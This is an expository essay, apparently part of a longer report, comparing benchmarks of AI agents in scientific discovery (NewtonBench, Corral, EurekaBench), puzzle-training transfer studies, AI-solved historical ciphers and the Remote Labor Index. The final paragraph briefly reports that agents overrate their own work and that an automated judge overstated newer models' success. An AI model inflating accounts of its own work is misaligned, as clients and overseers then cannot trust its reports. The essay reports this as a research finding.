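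*DISCOVERYWORLD* (2024) was an early attempt to test the whole cycle of inquiry. In each of its 120 tasks, set in a virtual world, the agent had to form hypotheses, design and run experiments, analyse the results and act on its conclusions. Human scientists found the tasks difficult but solvable, while the agents of the time failed most of them. It is hard to tell why an agent failed a task that involves so many steps, and later tests isolate smaller parts of the cycle.

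### Gravity with a different exponent

To make 324 tasks that models could not solve from memory, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, altered known laws from 12 areas of physics. One such alteration, which *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives as an example, changes how gravity depends on distance:

*F* = *G*′ × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*¹·⁵, where the real law has *r*².

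The agent sets the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, then reads the force. Suppose it starts with two masses of 1 at a distance of 1, and the force is 8. It then doubles one mass, and the force doubles to 16. Both readings fit Newton's law, and so would any other reading at this distance, because 1 to any power is 1. An agent that varies only the masses could therefore submit Newton's law, and all its measurements would fit, even if the simulation uses a different power of distance.

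Moving the bodies to a distance of 4 reveals the change. With both masses at 1, the real law predicts a force of 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5, but the reading is 1. The force has fallen by a factor of 8, and 4¹·⁵ = 8, so the exponent is 1.5. If each reading could be wrong by up to 10%, these two distances would only narrow the exponent to between about 1.36 and 1.64. Choosing a distance of 100 instead of 4 would narrow it to between about 1.46 and 1.54, with no change in the arithmetic.

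The task is still much narrower than research. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench tells the agent which variables matter. An exponent of 1.5 is also new only in a limited sense, since a program that tries different powers would soon find it. It is more like arithmetic in base 9 than a new basic rule.

NewtonBench makes the tasks harder by complicating the equation or embedding it in a larger system. Zheng and colleagues found that models' success fell sharply as the systems became more complex, and that even small amounts of noise greatly reduced it. Giving stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them worse, because they stopped exploring too early and accepted a law that fit the data reasonably well. Code can't replace measurements the agent never took, though it helped every model in the Witness games.

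Those were 2025 models. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) tested eleven newer ones on simulated worlds whose laws of motion differ from ours. The agent proposes several rounds of experiments, then submits an explanation and a program that predicts how objects move. The strongest agents passed only half of the worlds, and they consistently failed where something unobserved affected the motion. Nobody has published results on these worlds for the autumn's strongest models, so the best pass rate may now be higher.

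Altered worlds also need a check for agents that expect a trick. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, a test from October 2026, includes one in its first scene, an ordinary room with three movable balls and a grey tile that does nothing. An agent that reports strange physics there is guessing. Each of the other basic scenes changes one law.

### Hiding what the variables mean

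*PhysGym* (2025) instead controls how much the agent knows in advance. As an illustration, an agent might have to find how far a ball falls in a given time. With a full description, it can recall the formula and confirm it with one measurement. If it sees only the names "g", "t" and "distance", it can still guess the topic. If the variables are called *x*₁, *x*₂ and *y*, it has to work out from the readings that *y* = ½*x*₁*x*₂². Because the law stays the same, the difference in success measures how much prior knowledge helps.

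Models ran more experiments when they had less prior information, as a sensible investigator would. Prior knowledge mattered most on the hardest tasks. This is consistent with the earlier point that a puzzle score that partly reflects knowledge might predict laboratory success better than one that depends less on it. Scores on respelled language puzzles should therefore better predict success on the version of the laboratory tasks with anonymous variables than on the version with a full description, though nobody has tested this.

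### Short questions and long investigations

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed attempt to predict laboratory success from a static test. The researchers built Corral, a set of environments covering eight scientific domains, and ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in it more than 25,000 times. All three models are over a year old.

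In four of the domains, the agent mostly has to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building models of catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict material properties, and operating a real atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, requires searching through many possible routes. In the last three, the agent has to discover something hidden: the ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule from its spectra, or the wiring of a circuit.

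The agent identifies ions, for example, by adding reagents, watching for coloured precipitates and holding samples in a flame. Each test uses up some of the sample, so wasteful experiments leave less for later ones. The easiest level has three to five candidate ions and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike. The circuit task needs much less background knowledge. The agent measures the resistance between pairs of points and works out which resistors connect them, using tools that supply the standard formulas. Of the tasks in Corral, this is the closest to a knowledge-independent puzzle in which the solver chooses the evidence.

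For each domain, experts also wrote between 20 and 106 multiple-choice questions about facts and between 20 and 29 that called for reasoning. A statistical method called item response theory turned the answers into estimates of ability. It assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability in that domain, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. When *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. Ríos-García and colleagues fitted this separately to the two kinds of question, so each model received a knowledge estimate and a reasoning estimate for each domain.

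They then used these estimates, together with the environment, its level, the harness and the length of the tool descriptions, to predict how often agents succeeded. This analysis produced the shares of explained variance mentioned in the second section, 41.4% for reasoning ability and 1.5% for the harness. The environment and its level accounted for another 30.1%. Agents with better reasoning succeeded more often in all 16 combinations of environment and level, but the size of the effect varied widely. An increase of one standard deviation in reasoning ability would raise a 10% success rate to 15% at the smallest estimated effect and to 97% at the largest.

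The raw scores show what this means for prediction. Each cell below gives the share of reasoning questions answered correctly, then the average task score at the easiest level with a harness that uses structured tool calls:

| Domain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit wiring | 70%, 73% | 45%, 47% | 40%, 0% |
| Ions in a solution | 70%, 56% | 60%, 16% | 30%, 6% |
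| Structure from spectra | 31%, 25% | 31%, 6% | 14%, 6% |
| Molecular simulation | 95%, 80% | 95%, 60% | 95%, 13% |

Scores on the questions ranked the models correctly for circuits and ions, but were much worse at predicting the models' actual task scores. GPT-OSS-120B answered one more of the 20 circuit questions correctly than GPT-4o, but it solved almost half of the circuits while GPT-4o solved none. In molecular simulation, all three models answered 95% of the questions correctly, but their task scores ranged from 13% to 80%.

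This only weakly supports using puzzles as predictors, because the reasoning questions were specific to each domain. One describes a black salt that dissolves in nitric acid to give a green solution, which forms a red precipitate with a reagent called DMG. A solver who doesn't know that DMG is a test for nickel can hardly begin. The study therefore supports the idea that short questions about a laboratory can predict success there. It didn't test whether questions about invented grammars could also predict it.

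With three models, the study also can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Any other difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other two, such as in handling long records or following formats, would produce much the same pattern. The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% to the base model as a whole, and an appendix gives 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning together. A safer conclusion is that the choice of model mattered a great deal.

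The harness's 1.5% is an average, and some individual effects were much larger. On the catalyst surfaces, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0% in one harness and 100% in the other. Formatting errors in its replies affected 41% of its runs. The statistical analysis assumed that each harness had the same effect on every model, so it could not represent a harness that greatly lowered one model's scores but barely changed another's.

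Both harnesses were also very simple. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate one, which records each hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and any open questions, and makes the agent review this record before submitting an answer. With the same models and number of experiments, it improved accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9% relative to the best alternative harness, equivalent to going from 50% to 60%. But more elaborate harnesses don't always help. In *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026), one model analysed data from 40 published studies in four different coding agents, and the average scores all fell between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. General-purpose harnesses may be nearly interchangeable for this kind of work, while one built to correct a particular weakness can still improve results.

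### Evidence that agents collected and didn't use

Ríos-García and colleagues also studied how the agents reasoned. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of runs, with labels such as hypothesis, test, evidence and judgment. In a second pass, the model linked related steps, such as a test and the hypothesis it addressed. It had to support every label and link with a quotation. A program then searched the resulting diagrams for good and bad patterns.

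| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never revised a belief | 71% |
| The agent collected evidence and didn't use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent changed its mind because of contrary evidence | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested possible structures for an unknown molecule and received a list of 20 that included the right one. It then tried other structures one by one without consulting the list. In another run, it wrote that its proposed molecule must be wrong because the molecule should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three, but it still submitted that proposal.

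The 68% is the share of runs with at least one unused piece of evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. A high percentage doesn't necessarily indicate a weak agent, because longer runs offer more chances for a lapse. If an agent overlooks 5% of its observations at random, 40% of runs with ten observations will contain a lapse, and so will 79% of runs with 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model, made more tool calls than the others, which may be why it left evidence unused in 81% of its runs and GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 35%.

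Three experts reviewed 25 runs and accepted 95.7% of the model's labels and links. This check was limited, because the experts were judging existing labels and rarely agreed on which ones were wrong. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.067, where 1 is perfect, though this measure is unreliable when nearly every verdict is "correct". The check therefore supports the labelling in general but doesn't show that it is accurate in difficult cases.

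A further experiment gave agents either the opening or nearly all of an earlier successful run and let them continue. On procedural tasks, one or two good steps were enough to raise success above the usual level. On tasks involving ions, spectra and chemical syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. These steps supplied evidence and reasoning, whereas the rule cards in Witness supplied the answer. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the models' reasoning and that no harness alone can fix it. However, the opening steps of an ion identification may contain too little evidence to help. Yu and colleagues' harness also did reduce both unsupported claims and failures to revise beliefs, though with different models.

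### Agents that update well but experiment badly

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, November 2026) seems to contradict Corral. The study gave ten agents a list of 20 ways in which a catalyst might turn one substance into another. Each agent had five experiments to find out which of these the simulation used. For each experiment, the agent chose the starting amounts of the raw material, the product and the catalyst, and the simulation returned noisy measurements over time.

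Two language models scored each of four steps in the agents' written reasoning from 0 to 2. Nearly all agents updated their beliefs well, and most could explain how the remaining mechanisms differed. Agents varied much more in designing an experiment to separate those mechanisms and in predicting what each one would produce. Agents with better design scores identified the mechanism more often (rank correlation of 0.92), as did agents with better prediction scores (0.74).

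For example, two agents working on the same reaction both correctly narrowed the list to the same few mechanisms. One proposed running the reaction with very little raw material, because the reaction would stall if its mechanism needed extra raw material and continue otherwise. The other proposed adding some product at the start, which had little to do with how its main candidates differed.

The design result calls for some caution because only one of the two chemists who scored a sample of the reasoning agreed closely with the language models' design scores (0.82). The other agreed less (0.58, with a confidence interval that includes zero). Good explanations also don't guarantee good experiments. When Kuroki and colleagues told agents to work through the four steps explicitly, average prediction scores rose for all nine models tested, but no model's accuracy clearly improved.

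Corral's agents seldom revised their beliefs, whereas almost every agent here updated well. A more likely reason than newer models is that Kuroki and colleagues' agents had a tool that reported, after every experiment, how well each of the 20 mechanisms fitted the data. To update its beliefs, an agent only had to read a list of numbers. In Corral, it had to think of the hypotheses itself and decide whether an observation, such as a pale precipitate, counted against one of them. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o took part in both studies. It never revised a belief in 78% of its Corral runs, but it updated well in the catalyst study.

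Updating beliefs is still a problem where no such tool exists. When Yu and colleagues sorted the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on NewtonBench and on a test about enzymes, about a quarter came from keeping a belief after recognising evidence against it. On NewtonBench, the most common error was making claims that the agent's own data didn't support, and on the enzyme test it was exploring too few possibilities. The studies' findings about experiments are more consistent. Many of Corral's agents never tested their hypotheses, and many of the catalyst agents tested theirs poorly.

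The catalyst study also comes close to measuring only the first stage of the three-stage model described in the second section. An agent succeeds if the true mechanism best fits the data the agent collected, whatever the agent believes. The test therefore scores the evidence and leaves most of the inference to a tool, whereas a language puzzle supplies the evidence and scores the inference. Nobody has compared models' scores on the two, but a strong correlation would be good evidence for the fourth premise, that the other skills an agent needs improve along with reasoning.

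### Accurate predictions and scientific insight

Unlike the tests so far, which have known answers, *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 26 partly solved research problems, such as how Antarctic ice shelves flow and why two models of a fusion reactor predict different power outputs. Agents experimented in a simulator for up to four hours, then submitted an explanation and a program that makes predictions. Geng and colleagues scored the predictions on new data and had two language models judge whether the explanations could answer 306 questions about scientific insights, such as why ice deforms differently when stretched and when squeezed.

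| Agent's model | Predictive accuracy | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% |
| Human scientists' published work | 48.8% | 69.7% |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the human solutions but supported far fewer insights. Part of that gap comes from the questions, many of which Geng and colleagues drew from the same human research. An agent that discovered something else of value would get no credit for it.

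Within a single problem, the agents' rankings by accuracy and by insight were only slightly similar. The average correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.32. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.20 means that the two rankings put about 60% of pairs of agents in the same order and 40% in opposite orders. Geng and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't reliably indicate insight.

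That is right for a single problem, but the average accuracy and insight scores in the table agree much better. Of the 21 pairs of models, 18 are in the same order on both measures, two are reversed and one is tied on accuracy, which gives a tau of 0.78. Much of the disagreement within problems is probably noise that averages out. Even so, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have the same accuracy but differ by 13 points on insight, so accuracy alone can hide a large difference between two leading models.

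Agents may also have missed insights because they weren't told what to look for, as in a game with an unstated goal. When Geng and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance on two problems, insight's contribution to its combined score rose by 32.5 and 15.8 percentage points. The experts who reviewed the agents' records also found that the agents used experiments poorly. In the fusion problem, Fable 5.1 identified a numerical setting in the simulator as a possible cause of one result, but never changed the setting to check.

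### What a language puzzle asks of an investigator

A language puzzle tests part of what scientific inquiry requires, because the solver has to give up a rule as soon as one sentence contradicts it. The agent that submitted a molecule with the wrong number of hydrogen atoms failed at this, and a puzzle with the same kind of contradiction could have exposed the fault.

The puzzle's author has already done much of the remaining work. Every translation is correct, so the solver never has to ask whether a surprising example is a mistake, as scientists often must. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that was impossible under the accepted theory, and Bisht and colleagues suggest that a statistical model would probably have dismissed it. The puzzle's author has also ensured that only one plausible explanation fits, whereas laboratory data may fit several. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific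 Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* found that models often produced a better law than the one they finally chose.

Agents in TruthInsightBench earned about 35 of 45 points for evidence that others could check, but only about 2 of 15 for testing rival explanations with controls and almost none of the 10 for confirming a result on separate data. Language puzzles have no equivalent of a control experiment or a second dataset, so an agent that solves them perfectly might do well or badly on these last two measures.

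Puzzle writers could add some of what is missing, for example by including one wrong translation and warning the solver about it. Puzzles would still omit other parts of science. Bisht and colleagues point out that people still choose the problems for today's AI scientists, that laboratories rarely publish their failed attempts, and that making a new material can take months and produce a result that needs interpreting.

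## Training on puzzles and testing elsewhere

If puzzle and game scores rise together across models, the two tasks may require the same ability, or bigger models may be better at everything. Training experiments can help separate these explanations. Researchers train one model only on puzzles and test it on another task before and after. The model's size and pretraining stay the same, so if its score on the other task rises, the two tasks must share something that training can improve. The same idea underlies Cronbach and Meehl's coaching criterion for people, which is whether coaching for a test also improves schoolwork.

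Transfer is the effect of practising one task on performance in another. A score on one task can predict performance in another without transfer. For example, students with large vocabularies may tend to do well in mathematics, but memorising a dictionary won't teach them algebra. Transfer can also occur without making a score useful for prediction. Practice might teach a weak model to print its answers in the required format, which would raise its scores on both tasks, but this effect wouldn't help anyone choose between two strong models that already format their answers correctly.

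### Practising on hidden rules

Ning and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, on 22 Witness games whose rules don't appear in the private games. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each game several times and training makes the behaviour in its better attempts more likely. The reward for an attempt was

levels solved + 0.5 (for solving all ten) − 0.005 × calls to the model.

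An attempt that solves four levels in 100 calls earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. If the eight attempts at that game average 2.0, this one scores 1.5 above average, and training reinforces every reply in it equally. The model earns nothing for stating a rule correctly.

The 27B model's score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67, or about 1.4 levels per run, up from 0.8. In one training game, it went from 1.2 to 6.4 levels on boards it had practised. It improved almost as much on unseen boards with the same rules, from 0.8 to 5.9, so it hadn't just memorised the training boards.

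The 9B model didn't improve even on the games it practised, so its result is weak evidence about whether skills learned from the games transfer to other tasks.

Much of what the larger model learned was probably how to draw valid paths. On the public validation games, training raised its score from 8.0 to 15.9 without the rules, and raised it far more with the rule card described earlier. A model that had only become better at discovering rules would not have improved so much at using rules it was given. The trained model also discarded more of the rules it had proposed, which is some sign that it became better at discovery. But giving extra weight to replies that first proposed a lasting rule brought no further gain. Ning and colleagues suggest this is because a wrong rule can last a whole game.

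### Four tests outside the games

Ning and colleagues then gave the 27B model four tests unrelated to drawing paths. In CipherBank, the model has to decrypt messages in ciphers that the benchmark's makers invented. In PhysGym, it has to find physical laws, and they gave it as little prior information as possible. The other two tests are based on an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, which was that the numbers increase, and let them propose other triples to find it.

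*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a test with 50 hidden rules. A model can try up to 30 triples, is told whether each one fits, and then gets one guess at the rule. Suppose (2, 4, 6) fits, and the possible rules are that the numbers increase, are all even, go up in twos, or are all positive. Trying (4, 6, 8) eliminates none of these rules, because it fits all four. If the correct rule is that the numbers increase, trying (−5, 0, 3) eliminates the other three, because it fits only that rule.

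Banatt and colleagues measured how well models choose such triples by generating 2,000 possible rules and counting how many each model's tests ruled out. The best model of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guessed 14 of the 50 rules correctly. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which tended to do better on static tests, got 13 and 12. Banatt and colleagues think the o1 models reasoned well but stopped collecting evidence too early. However, a difference of one or two rules could easily be chance.

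In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether models try to refute their own guesses about a hidden rule. A model might start with (−9, 55, −71), which fits several rules, such as "all odd" and "the middle number is the largest". It states a guess before each test. If it guesses "all odd", testing three more odd numbers is compatible with that guess. Testing a triple that contains an even number is incompatible, and if that triple fits the hidden rule, the guess is wrong. Across eleven models, those that made more incompatible tests tended to find more rules.

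After 20 rounds of training on Witness games, the 27B model's results changed as follows:

| Test | What the score counts | Before | After | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | Messages decrypted exactly | 73.8% | 78.6% | +4.8 | Excludes zero |
| WILT | Possible rules eliminated in five tests | 86.3% | 88.6% | +2.3 | Excludes zero |
| PhysGym | Laws found | 44.7% | 48.1% | +3.4 | Lower end at zero |
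| Failing to Falsify | Incompatible tests | 50.7% | 55.4% | +6.1 | Includes zero |

The last gain comes from a matched subset with a slightly lower starting score. The average gain was 4.1 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 6.2.

This is decent evidence that the games taught the model something useful beyond the games themselves. But two of the four scores measure how a model experiments rather than whether it finds the answer, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A gain in that ratio would therefore be weak evidence of better rule discovery, even if its interval excluded zero. Scores on CipherBank and PhysGym, the two tests that count correct solutions, also rose by an average of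 4.1 points.

The average gain of 4.1 is also the highest of four that Ning and colleagues measured. They tested two versions of the training method, each after 10 and 20 rounds, and the other three average gains were 1.6, 1.6 and 2.7. They didn't train a comparison model on something else, such as mathematics, so their results don't rule out that any reinforcement learning of similar length would have produced similar gains.

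### Practising with stated rules

The argument from puzzle scores depends on transfer in the other direction, from static puzzles to environments with hidden rules. None of the studies here tests exactly that, and none focuses on training with puzzles about unfamiliar languages. The closest studies use puzzles and games whose rules are given in the prompt.

In *Enigmata*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) built 36 kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, ciphers and logic problems, with programs to check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B first to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, then with reinforcement learning. Qwen's score rose from 54.7% to 65.0% on KOR-Bench, the test with invented rules, and from 16.6% to 60.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam.

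These gains can't be credited to puzzles, because half the training material in both stages was mathematics. The whole gain on AIME came from the imitation stage, which brought the score to 62.0%. Chen and colleagues saw no transfer from puzzles to general reasoning in this model.

Chen and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment on a much larger model, Seed1.5-Thinking. They trained two versions from the same base on the same data, but added 20,000 puzzles for one of them. The version trained on puzzles scored 0.4 to 1.9 points higher on three mathematics tests and one science test, which they call almost a "free lunch". The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 questions, so 1.9 points is a little over half a question.

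Faults in the puzzles may have held back the gains. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) drops Enigmata's crosswords because a program had assembled them with made-up filler letters. It also reports that the checkers for two other puzzles accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid, so a correct answer could go unrewarded. The choice of puzzles also affects the gains. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, a pipeline expanded 400 families of logic puzzles into 953, and training on the new puzzles worked better than training on the originals. When the originals came from Enigmata, the advantage was 3.0 points on the 2025 AIME. This comparison does not show how much the new puzzles improve on training without puzzles.

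Two other studies trained models on games. In *lmgame-Bench*, Qwen2.5-7B practised on small versions of Sokoban or Tetris. After Sokoban, it solved 29.5% of problems in Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, when the blocks appeared as a table, up from 9.0%. Its success at WebShop, a simulated online shop, rose from 7.0% to 19.1%. Its school mathematics didn't improve, and its accuracy at writing database queries fell from 25.0% to 17.5%. A control model that practised only school mathematics improved little or not at all at Sokoban, Tetris and Blocksworld, so the gains on planning weren't just a general effect of reinforcement learning.

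Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had models play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. The models were then tested on six mathematics tests and two broader exams. For comparison, some models instead imitated 25,000 games by a stronger model. The average scores were:

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
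| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

### Format, length and skills the model already had

Gains like these can have causes other than better reasoning, and the WebShop result is the clearest example. In the main experiment, the prompt told the model to write its thoughts between special tags before acting. Without this instruction, the untrained model succeeded 37.9% of the time, almost twice as often as the trained model did with it. The gain from Sokoban training therefore came mostly from recovering some of the performance lost to an unsuitable format. When neither training nor testing used the tags, training raised success from 37.9% to 43.8%. With 256 test cases, this difference could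 be chance.

The Blocksworld gain is more robust, since it remained when the researchers removed the tags at test time. But it depended on how the prompt presented the blocks, even though the stacking problems were the same. With tags, the model did much better after training when the prompt showed the blocks as a list or a table, but no better when it described them in words (64.1%, compared with 64.7% before training). Training on Sokoban may therefore have improved the model's reading of compact diagrams as much as its planning.

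Longer reasoning may also explain the gains. On the private Witness games, the untrained 27B model scored 6.4 and solved 112 levels at its highest reasoning setting. Ning and colleagues trained and tested it with that reasoning mode off, and after practice it scored 5.4 and solved 122 levels. So practice helped about as much as letting the model reason for longer, and the trained model learned to write more analysis in each reply. This explanation is less convincing for the four outside tests, where both versions had the reasoning mode on and the same length limit, though the trained version may still have used more of that limit.

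In Liu and colleagues' experiment, replies during games stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters while the average exam score rose from 40% to 47%. Longer game replies therefore can't explain the improvement, although the exam answers may have become longer.

Training may also bring out skills that a model already has. The first three models in the self-play table had no instruction training and gained 8.0 to 10.5 points. The other two, including Llama, had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length, and gained 2.0 and 1.4. Llama started at 23.9%, so it had plenty of room to improve, and it would probably have gained more if the games had taught a new way of reasoning. Perhaps the games taught the first three to work through a problem step by step, which ordinary training would also have done. The models that people rank by puzzle scores have nearly always had such training,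 so the gains of one or two points are more relevant.

Prompting can sometimes substitute for training. Jhaveri and colleagues told models to try a triple with the opposite property, or to look for two complementary rules at once. These instructions raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned at length before answering. The models could evidently look for counterexamples but seldom did so unprompted. Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models to do this without the instructions. The trained models also did better on the Blicket test, a different rule-discovery task, and became better at correcting their own wrong answers in mathematics. They seem to have carried over a habit, which could still be very useful to an agent in an unfamiliar environment.

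### Brain training and broken rankings

Human trials give another reason to expect modest transfer. *Putting brain training to the test* (Owen et al., 2010) reported on 11,430 people who did online exercises for six weeks. One group practised reasoning, planning and problem-solving, another practised skills such as memory and attention, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. People improved at every exercise they practised, but the researchers found no transfer to other tests, even closely related ones.

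The volunteers were more like Llama than the base models, because adults have already spent years learning to reason. They also practised far less than a model does in reinforcement learning, so the trial can't rule out transfer in AI. But it does show why puzzle scores could still be useful even if training on puzzles didn't transfer. People's intelligence scores correlate at 0.43 with how well they handle unfamiliar simulated systems, even though a few weeks of practice on reasoning exercises may improve little else.

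Weak transfer does cause trouble when some test-takers practise and others don't. Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-32B and two stronger reasoning models show how:

| Model | Enigmata puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | KOR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before training | 12.6% | 6.0% | 54.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after training | 62.6% | 32.8% | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| o1 | 54.9% | 29.0% | 69.9% | 74.3% |
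| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.2% | 17.8% | 71.7% | 79.8% |

Before training, Qwen2.5-32B scored below o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on all four tests, so its puzzle scores ranked it correctly. After training on Enigmata's puzzles and ARC's public training puzzles, it ranked first on both of those tests, but it still scored below the other two models on KOR-Bench, which it hadn't trained on, and on the new AIME problems. Choosing among the three by their scores on Enigmata and ARC would have meant picking the model that did worst on the other tests.

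## From test environments to real work

Most people care about AI test scores because they want to know whether a model can do useful work. If puzzle skill carries over to any real work, it should carry over to work that resembles puzzles, such as solving old ciphers.

### Reading old ciphers

In the autumn of 2026, people used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church gave GPT-6 Astra a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, and the model broke the code in six hours. Church verified the result with Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers and says that AI has cracked most of them since mid-September.

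In both a cipher and a language puzzle, the solver looks for one set of correspondences that makes sense of the whole text. But a cipher comes without the translations that a language puzzle includes, so a codebreaker has to know what a plausible message looks like. Suppose each number stands for one letter of English, and a word reads 7-3-3-7. It could be *noon*, *deed* or *Otto*. If 3-7 also appears as a word, *deed* is ruled out because 3-7 would then be *ed*. *Noon* gives *on* and *Otto* gives *to*, so choosing between them may require knowing whether an officer called Otto served in the campaign.

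A standard calculation shows how much knowledge of the language matters in solving a cipher. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, so finding the right one takes log₂(26!), or about 88 bits of information. A letter chosen at random carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English text carries only about 1.5 because English is so predictable. The difference of 3.2 bits per letter helps eliminate wrong keys, so about 28 letters of text (88 ÷ 3.2) are enough to determine the key. If the solver knew nothing about English, every string of letters would seem equally likely and no amount of text would be enough.

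A cipher is not a knowledge-independent puzzle. Church says he needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period, presumably because the model already knew enough French and history. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data for them. Astra also had to read the symbols from a blurry scan of a 1969 French Army journal, whereas puzzles are usually given as clean text. Transcription and codebreaking normally take different specialists, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026).

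In other ways, ciphers suit current models well. A solver can try any number of guesses without penalty, and the right one usually turns nonsense into readable text. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, writes that AI is good at problems that involve a lot of searching and testing. Schneier's example is a 370-year-old cipher that Claude Fable 5.1 reportedly solved in 44 minutes. The solution is in doubt because a reader replied with a link to a refutation, and the cipher is only two lines long, so a wrong answer could also look convincing.

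The ciphers show that skills like those tested by language puzzles can be useful outside tests. They are weaker evidence that puzzle scores predict anything, because people publicise their successes and nobody has counted the failures. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have solved ciphers, but no study has compared models' puzzle scores with the number of ciphers they solve.

### What paid work adds

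A codebreaker knows the goal, has the coded text and can usually tell when the code is broken, whereas people who pay for work often have only a vague idea of what they want, leave out information and find the result hard to check.

The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses real freelance projects. The Decoder reports 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare each agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement to build trust in a tree-care company, and supplied only a recorded voiceover. The agent has to decide what would look trustworthy, and it can't run a program to check whether it succeeded.

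The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an automation rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest as of summer 2026. Less than eight months earlier, the best agent's rate was 2.5%. Better harnesses may account for some of the increase, as the newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the first one's drafts.

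Claude Opus 4.8, which reached the gold-medal standard on the 2026 linguistics olympiad problems, had an automation rate of 8.3%. GPT-5.5, which scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2, had a rate of 6.3%. The puzzle scores did not predict how little of this work the models would complete. Much of the work requires skills that puzzles don't test, such as 3D modelling and video editing.

Models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They can't yet transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art work that would take a person hours.

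Checking the results was a bigger problem. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. The Center also built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. It ranked the models well (a rank correlation of 0.90) but greatly overestimated what the newest ones could do. Agents also overrate their own work, which is why the Center added the critic.

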